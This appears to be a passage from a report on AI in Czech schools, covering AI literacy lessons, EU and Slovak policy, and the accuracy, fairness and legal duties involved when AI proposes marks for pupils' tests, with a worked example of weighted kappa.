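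NPI also advises schools to use AI under a school licence, within the Microsoft or Google environment they already have, partly to protect personal data. It says teachers should explain for each task when AI is appropriate and when pupils are meant to think for themselves. The advice to teachers is probably the most useful of all, because the harm found in research comes mainly from pupils giving AI the work that was supposed to teach them something.

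*4 kroky ke smysluplnému učení s AI*, an NPI guide for years 6 to 9 and secondary schools, shows how a teacher might change a lesson's goal from listing the countries of the EU to a task that uses AI. Pupils would use it to find economic data on some member countries, then judge the information and assess how membership has affected those countries' development. This task is more interesting but far harder, and economists disagree about the answer. A pupil who can't name the members is less likely to notice when a chatbot includes Norway among them, so it would work better to teach the list first and then set the new task than to replace one with the other.

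Schools therefore have some non-binding guidance, which each school has to turn into rules. In an April analysis, Krcháková (2026) called the Czech response rather unsystematic and wrote that schools need clearer rules, support with methods and certainty about how to include AI in teaching and assessment. NPI's own figures on school rules are consistent with this assessment.

### The Commission's certificate

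On 5 November 2026 the European Commission presented an education and skills package that includes a plan to pilot an AI literacy certificate from the 2027/28 school year. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that the certificate would go to 15-year-olds who meet its requirements. They would have to understand how AI works, check its output and know when to switch it off, according to *L'Union européenne prépare un certificat sur l'IA pour les élèves* (Loupia, 2026).

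Most of the package concerns problems other than AI. Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) lists measures on basic skills, teachers' careers and vocational training, and notes that one of the proposals stresses teachers' say in how schools use AI. The Commission proposed two recommendations, which the Council, where the member states' governments vote, has yet to adopt. Even if adopted, they would not be binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026). The package therefore gives Czech schools no new duty to teach AI.

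The certificate could still influence them. Parents may ask for lessons that lead to it if they think it will help a 15-year-old get into a good secondary school. But the pilot starts a year before the curriculum reform, so if Czech schools join at the start, their first candidates will have learned about AI under the present curriculum. Much also depends on the form of the test. A multiple-choice paper could show whether pupils know that chatbots make mistakes, but only a practical task could show whether they can find one.

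### Slovakia's faster route

Slovakia is making AI a compulsory part of secondary school teaching, starting with gymnáziá and later extending to other secondary schools, according to *Študentov čaká nová realita, AI bude povinnou súčasťou vyučovania* (Kohár, 2026). The Slovak computing curriculum, *Informatika*, describes the kind of content planned, which covers how AI systems work with data, how they can support learning and creativity, and what risks they bring.

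The Slovak ministry also gives teachers at basic and secondary schools free access to advanced versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Mistral and Gemini. In Czechia, NPI recommends using school licences. Free access doesn't ensure that teachers use the tools well, or at all. In October 2026 the Slovak ministry reminded heads to activate their accounts, as reported in Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva pripomína riaditeľom aktiváciu účtu pre AI nástroje* (2026).

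Slovakia begins with teenagers, most of whom probably use AI already, and so avoids the harder question of what to teach young children. Czech officials could learn from this neighbour, whose public has almost the same expectations of AI. But gymnáziá select their pupils, so better results there than at other secondary schools wouldn't show that the AI lessons had worked.

### Whether AI lessons change what pupils do

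The main argument for AI lessons is that pupils use chatbots, chatbots make mistakes, and somebody should teach pupils to cope with those mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether the lessons achieve this than there is on learning with AI. The AILit Framework sets goals, but the research cited beside them is mostly about how AI systems work and what harm they can do.

Two of the trials of learning with AI partly address the question. In Nottingham, advice on how to learn with AI did not raise students' scores. The test in the Nigerian trial covered knowledge of AI, but its combined score does not show how much pupils learned about AI or whether they became more careful with it.

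Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is also different from checking their answers. A pupil could get full marks for explaining why AI invents facts and still copy an essay from it that evening without checking it. Questionnaires about pupils' confidence would be no better at showing whether they can work with AI, since pupils in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning.

A convincing trial would give AI lessons to some classes, chosen at random, and later hand all pupils a faulty AI answer without a warning. It would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 390 in each group. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a trial that assigns whole classes has to multiply this number by

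1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pupils in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and a share of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so each group needs about 1,330 pupils, or 54 classes. A single school can't run a trial this large, but the Czech ministry could, for example by choosing at random which volunteer schools receive new AI materials first.

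PISA 2029 will test media and AI literacy for the first time, so Czechia will be able to compare its 15-year-olds with those elsewhere. Because pupils aren't randomly assigned to lessons in these skills, the scores won't show whether the lessons made the difference. Nor will they show how well the new Czech curriculum works, because the pupils tested will already be past the sixth year when sixth-year pupils start it in September 2028.

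### The case against early or compulsory lessons

Many pupils struggle with more basic skills than using AI. Xinhua reports from the EU's analysis of PISA 2025 that 33.9% of 15-year-olds in the EU underachieve in mathematics and 31.3% in reading. A pupil who reads poorly can't check a chatbot against an encyclopedia, and time spent on AI leaves less time for reading. The lesson on the Vltava supports this objection in part, since pupils who know some geography will find the mistakes sooner.

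Defenders of AI lessons reply that schools don't have to choose between these lessons and reading, because pupils practise reading when they check an answer. Markéta Jedličková of AI dětem, a Czech non-profit that helps schools with AI, told Hospodářské noviny that the fear of weaker skills is legitimate, but that schools can avoid the damage if they respond in time. Eva Nečasová, its co-founder, argued that pupils who only have to look up a fact will learn nothing except how to ask a chatbot, so teachers should set tasks that require judgement. However, both work for an organisation that promotes such teaching, and pupils still need to know facts to exercise judgement.

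Both sides of the debate tend to understate how much age matters. Many Czech pupils aged 12 to 14 already use AI for schoolwork, so delaying AI lessons would not delay their use of it. The argument for basic skills is much stronger for seven-year-olds who are learning to write. They can sort devices or pretend to be robots without using a chatbot, and they lose little if they skip these activities.

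Privacy is easier to protect in class than at home. Children tell chatbots things about themselves, and the OECD and the European Union cite an American survey in which some teenagers had shared personal information with AI companions, chatbots designed for conversation. A school licence reduces the risk in a lesson, and a single screen operated by the teacher nearly removes it. Pupils have neither protection at home, which is a good reason to teach them what not to type.

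Timetables are crowded too. In the vocational programmes that lead to a trade certificate, schools must provide at least 96 lessons of computing over the whole course. Six lessons on AI would take up about 6% of that minimum. The usual answer is to spread AI across existing subjects, as the European framework does. But when all teachers share the task, it can easily go undone. A school can avoid this by specifying in its programme which subject covers each skill and in which year.

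The most serious objection to compulsory lessons is that many teachers aren't ready to give them. NPI has trained nearly 15,000 educators in AI in the past three years, but about a third of teachers have had no training. In the headline of Kohár's article on Slovakia, a school head says that nobody knows how the change there will turn out. A geography teacher can run the lesson on the Vltava with an atlas and a little preparation. Explaining how a language model produces its answers is harder, and teachers who misunderstand it will pass their mistakes on to their pupils.

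Pupils get voluntary lessons only if they happen to have an interested teacher. In Czechia, gymnázium pupils are already more likely than basic school pupils to have teachers who allow AI. A reasonable compromise would be to require a little practice in checking AI answers from about the sixth year, and leave the more technical lessons to schools that have trained someone to teach them.

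## Whether AI should mark pupils' tests

Only 13% of NMS's respondents would let AI take over marking from teachers. AI can also propose marks while teachers make the final decision. How well this works depends on how often the AI is wrong and how reliably the teacher notices its mistakes.

### From the test paper to the mark

Suppose a physics teacher has thirty tests in which pupils had to explain why ice floats. The teacher removes the names, scans the tests and gives them to a chatbot with the questions and marking criteria. A pupil might get one point for saying that water expands when it freezes and another for saying that this makes ice less dense than water.

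The chatbot turns the handwriting into text, compares each answer with the criteria, and proposes points, a mark and a short comment. The teacher reads the proposal beside the pupil's paper, accepts or changes it, and hands the test back.

How well a chatbot marks tests depends a lot on the criteria. An experienced teacher knows whether to give the point to a pupil who writes "lighter" instead of "less dense". If the criteria don't cover this, the chatbot will still propose a score, and it may give different scores to two pupils who wrote the same thing.

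### Where mistakes creep in

Some errors occur before marking begins, when a pupil's handwriting is transcribed. A handwritten Czech 1 has a long upstroke and can look like a 7, and one misread digit makes a correct calculation wrong. A teacher who checks only the typed version won't see the mistake.

AI may also mismark unusual answers. A pupil who writes that a kilogram of ice takes up more room than a kilogram of water has understood the physics without mentioning density, and a current chatbot would probably accept that answer. It is more likely to make a mistake when a pupil solves a mathematics problem with a drawing and the criteria give points only for setting up an equation.

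Chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same test can get a 2 on one attempt and a 3 on the next. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared AI marks with the average marks of human graders on two computer science exams, using many combinations of settings. In a few runs, the AI gave every student the same mark. In another run, it failed to mark one question for 13 students, even after repeated attempts. On each exam, the AI usually had the most trouble with one particular question (in 30 of 37 runs on one exam and 27 of 37 on the other). A teacher could find such a question in a trial run and mark it by hand.

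*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites research showing that AI marks sometimes bunch in the middle of the scale. On the Czech scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), an excellent test would get a 2 instead of a 1, and a failed test a 4 instead of a 5. Each mark looks plausible by itself, so the teacher would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them.

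Teachers are supposed to catch all this, but 7 percent of German teachers have already given marks produced by AI without checking them, according to *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Better software could make this problem worse. If the AI marks 28 out of 30 tests correctly, a teacher who reads them all carefully finds only two mistakes, and after a few classes like that may be tempted to skim.

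### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of tests to which the AI and the teacher gave the same mark. It ignores the size of disagreements, so a 2 instead of a 1 counts the same as a 5 instead of a 1. It also includes agreement by chance, since two markers who both give mostly 2s will often agree even if neither reads the tests.

Weighted kappa deals with both problems:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

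Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of pupils who got mark i from the teacher and mark j from the AI. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the share of pupils who got i from the teacher multiplied by the share who got j from the AI. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. Kappa is 1 if the two markers always agree and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

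Take ten pupils, a teacher and two marking programs:

| Marker | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Program X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Program Y | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Program X differs from the teacher by one mark on four of the ten pupils, so the average squared difference is 4/10 = 0.4. The chance level is the average squared difference over all 100 pairings of one of the teacher's ten marks with one of the program's ten, which is 2.42. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/2.42 = 0.83.

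Program Y agrees with the teacher on nine pupils out of ten but gives pupil A a 5 instead of a 1. That single error raises the average squared difference to 1.6, compared with 3.46 expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.54. Y has the higher share of identical marks but the lower kappa, and pupil A's parents would probably consider kappa the better measure.

Some researchers weight by the plain difference instead of its square. Program X would then score 0.68 for the same marks, so kappas from two studies are comparable only if both used the same weights. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that the squared version was the most common measure in its field. It also warns that correlations can be high when agreement is low. If a program marked every pupil one step too harshly, its marks would correlate perfectly with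 the teacher's even though every mark was wrong.

### Teachers disagree too

All these calculations treat the teacher's marks as correct, but a colleague would also mark some of the same ten tests differently. If two teachers agree with a kappa of 0.83, program X is about as good as a second teacher, but if they reach 0.95, it is clearly worse. A kappa for AI is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how well people agreed on the same work. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) allows this comparison because it uses double-marked work from the GCSE, an exam that English pupils take at about 16.

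Even when the level of agreement is equal, a program's errors can do more harm than teachers' errors. Over nine years of basic school, a pupil meets strict and lenient teachers, and their differences partly cancel out. If every school used the same program, a pupil whose writing style it misjudged would lose marks in every subject and every year.

### What recent studies found

The most encouraging result for Czech schools comes from Estonia. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested language models on essays from the country's national exams and found the models about as accurate and consistent as human raters. The models often agreed with the raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and their scores always stayed within the range of the human scores. Estonian has far fewer speakers than Czech, so the relatively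 small number of Czech speakers should not be an obstacle.

However, experts prepare detailed criteria for a national exam in advance, while a teacher may write the criteria for a classroom test the night before. The Estonian study also recommends that people keep responsibility for final decisions, even though the models did well.

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with a human marker and found a weighted kappa of 0.64 and a concordance coefficient of 0.81. Both measures reach 1 only when the two sets of marks are identical. A kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is conventionally called "substantial", but this doesn't show whether a second human would have agreed more closely with the first. The smaller GPT-5 nano had a lower kappa, which matters to schools that choose a cheaper model.

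The researchers also built a procedure that divided marking into separate steps based on the curriculum. It matched the human marks less well than simply asking the model for a mark. A school may therefore have to choose between marks that agree best with a teacher's and marks that are easiest to explain to a parent.

Other results conflict. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students in which AI and human scores had no significant correlation, and the AI marked more strictly. With that many students, even a weak correlation of 0.15 would have been significant. The same paper cites an evaluation across several courses in which AI marks correlated highly with the instructors', which may be partly because that evaluation used structured marking criteria.

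*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* concludes that agreement depends on the model, the instructions and the institution. In the research it reviews, results were best on standard public collections of essays and much weaker on smaller, real classroom tasks. A Czech school can't assume that a figure from Estonia or a supplier's brochure will hold for its own tests. It could try the software on a few dozen old tests that two teachers have marked separately, which would at least reveal large problems.

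### Fairness between pupils

Overall kappa can be high even when a program marks a small group of pupils unfairly. Suppose that 10 of 100 pupils have Ukrainian as their first language, and that the program marks each of them one step too harshly and everyone else correctly. With an ordinary spread of marks, kappa would still be well above 0.9.

To find such a bias, researchers have to compare the average gap between AI and human marks for each group. Even then, a gap may come from the teacher, who knows the pupils and may expect less of some of them. The comparison is much more convincing if the human markers don't know whose test they are marking.

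*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* reports that Wetzler and colleagues (2025) found AI more lenient than instructors towards weaker undergraduate psychology essays and harsher towards stronger ones. If AI marked school tests this way, strong pupils would be marked too harshly, and a 4 instead of a 5 could hide a weak pupil's need for help. The results of a school with many struggling pupils would also look better than they should.

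That finding concerns good and bad essays. AI could still give different marks to two equally good essays by pupils with different first languages, and a school with many foreign pupils should test for this before it relies on the software.

### How many teachers already do it

According to NPI ČR, 69% of Czech teachers who set homework never use AI to correct it. The share is 76% at basic schools, 64% at gymnázia and 54% at secondary vocational schools. At most 31% have used it for this, including those who tried it only once. Correcting homework matters less than marking a test, because a mistake in a homework comment rarely affects a report card.

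Vyšanský (2026) reports a lower figure for marking itself in the tabloid Blesk. The article, *Každý pátý německý učitel známkuje s pomocí AI* ("Every fifth German teacher marks with the help of AI"), reports that 12% of Czech teachers use AI in marking and that some users do not check the results.

The German figure probably comes from Bitkom, which Blesk lists among the article's keywords. In Bitkom's (2026) survey of 501 teachers, about 20% appear to use AI to check assignments or exams. "Check" is broader than "mark", since a teacher may only want help finding spelling mistakes. If the 20% and the 7% who have handed out unchecked AI marks are shares of the same group of teachers, roughly a third of those who check work with AI have handed out its marks unchecked at least once.

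The origin of the Czech 12% is less clear, but the figure is plausible. Euronews (2025) reported that in TALIS 2024, an OECD survey of teachers, 46% of Czech teachers used AI, and 26% of AI users across the EU assessed or marked work with it. If Czech users matched the EU average, 12% of all Czech teachers would have used AI this way, though the match may be a coincidence. Many more Czech teachers use AI now than in 2024, so the current share could well be higher.

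### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Schools may still use them, but the Act imposes duties on both the supplier and the school.

The supplier must assess and reduce the risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The system must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the problem when a teacher stops checking its marking.

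The school must follow the supplier's instructions, have people with the right training oversee the AI system, and keep its logs. It must also tell pupils that the system helps decide their marks. Public schools must assess the system's effect on pupils' rights before they first use it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision, such as a failed final exam, can ask for an explanation of the part AI played.

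Schools and suppliers have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers education. The duties will therefore begin during the 2027/28 school year, and they do not bind Czech schools that mark with AI before then.

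Lewis Silkin points out that not every AI system in education is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do a narrow task or only review what a person has already done. One of its examples is software that flags marks that depart from a teacher's usual pattern. Software that proposes marks is much harder to fit into the exemption, even if a teacher approves each one.

General chatbots pose a problem for schools because their makers don't sell them specifically for marking. Under the Act, an organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties, including writing technical documentation, which no basic school could realistically do for ChatGPT. According to NPI ČR, 86% of Czech schools rely on free access to AI tools and only 9% have bought licences for their teachers, so a teacher who marks with AI today is probably using a general chatbot. Before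 December 2027, schools will need either a product designed for marking or a rule against marking with general chatbots.

### Who answers for a mark

Czech law doesn't expressly deal with AI in education and doesn't forbid its use in teaching, according to digitalizace.rvp.cz's *Umělá inteligence a právo ve škole* (2024), a set of legal answers for schools. The law therefore has no special rule for a mark that a chatbot proposed. The teacher who gives the mark must be able to justify it, and the head teacher is responsible for how the school assesses its pupils.

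Parents who doubt a mark on a half-yearly report have three working days to ask the head teacher to review it. If the head teaches the subject, the regional authority handles the review instead. This procedure doesn't cover single classroom tests, so a parent who disagrees with a test mark has to talk to the teacher. The teacher will struggle to justify the mark if the only explanation is that the software proposed it.

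The teacher can avoid this by keeping a record of the criteria, the points for each question and any changes to the AI's proposal. Such records would also make ordinary marking easier to defend. Few teachers have time to write them by hand, but an AI system can draft them quickly.

### Saved time and the teacher's judgement

The time saved depends mostly on how carefully the teacher checks. Marking thirty tests by hand at four minutes each takes two hours. If scanning them takes 15 minutes and checking the AI's proposals takes two minutes per test, the teacher needs 75 minutes and saves 45. A teacher who only glances at the proposals might save an hour and a half, but would miss many of the errors described above.

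Experience in Britain suggests that AI may not save teachers much time. Tes' *Teachers' use of AI soars* (2026) reports that teachers there use AI far more than before, but that their working hours have changed little and their enthusiasm is fading rapidly. The finding on hours covers all uses of AI, so marking could save more time than other uses. Teachers may also spend the time they save on improving lessons, which would help pupils without reducing teachers' working hours.

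Faster feedback is the stronger argument for AI marking. Pupils who find out the same afternoon why an answer was wrong still remember how they reached it. A week later, many look only at the mark. AI can provide this feedback without marking tests that count. A wrong comment on a practice test the day before the real one does little damage, and pupils can question it in class.

Marking also shows teachers what their class has misunderstood. A teacher who reads thirty explanations of floating ice will notice that eight pupils think cold things are always lighter, and can start the next lesson with that mistake. AI can count such mistakes too, perhaps more thoroughly. But only the teacher will know that one of the eight was ill when the class covered density, or that another can explain it well aloud but struggles to write.

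It is debatable whether that knowledge should affect the mark. It helps a teacher write a useful comment and decide what a pupil should practise next, but it may also lead the teacher to read a vague answer generously when a good pupil wrote it. AI marking papers without names can't do that, so it might be fairer in this respect, since a test mark is supposed to mean the same for every pupil.

A teacher can get both advantages by marking first, without seeing the AI's proposed mark, and then rechecking any test where the two differ. This saves no time, so it makes sense mainly for tests that matter a lot, such as those that decide between two marks on a report.
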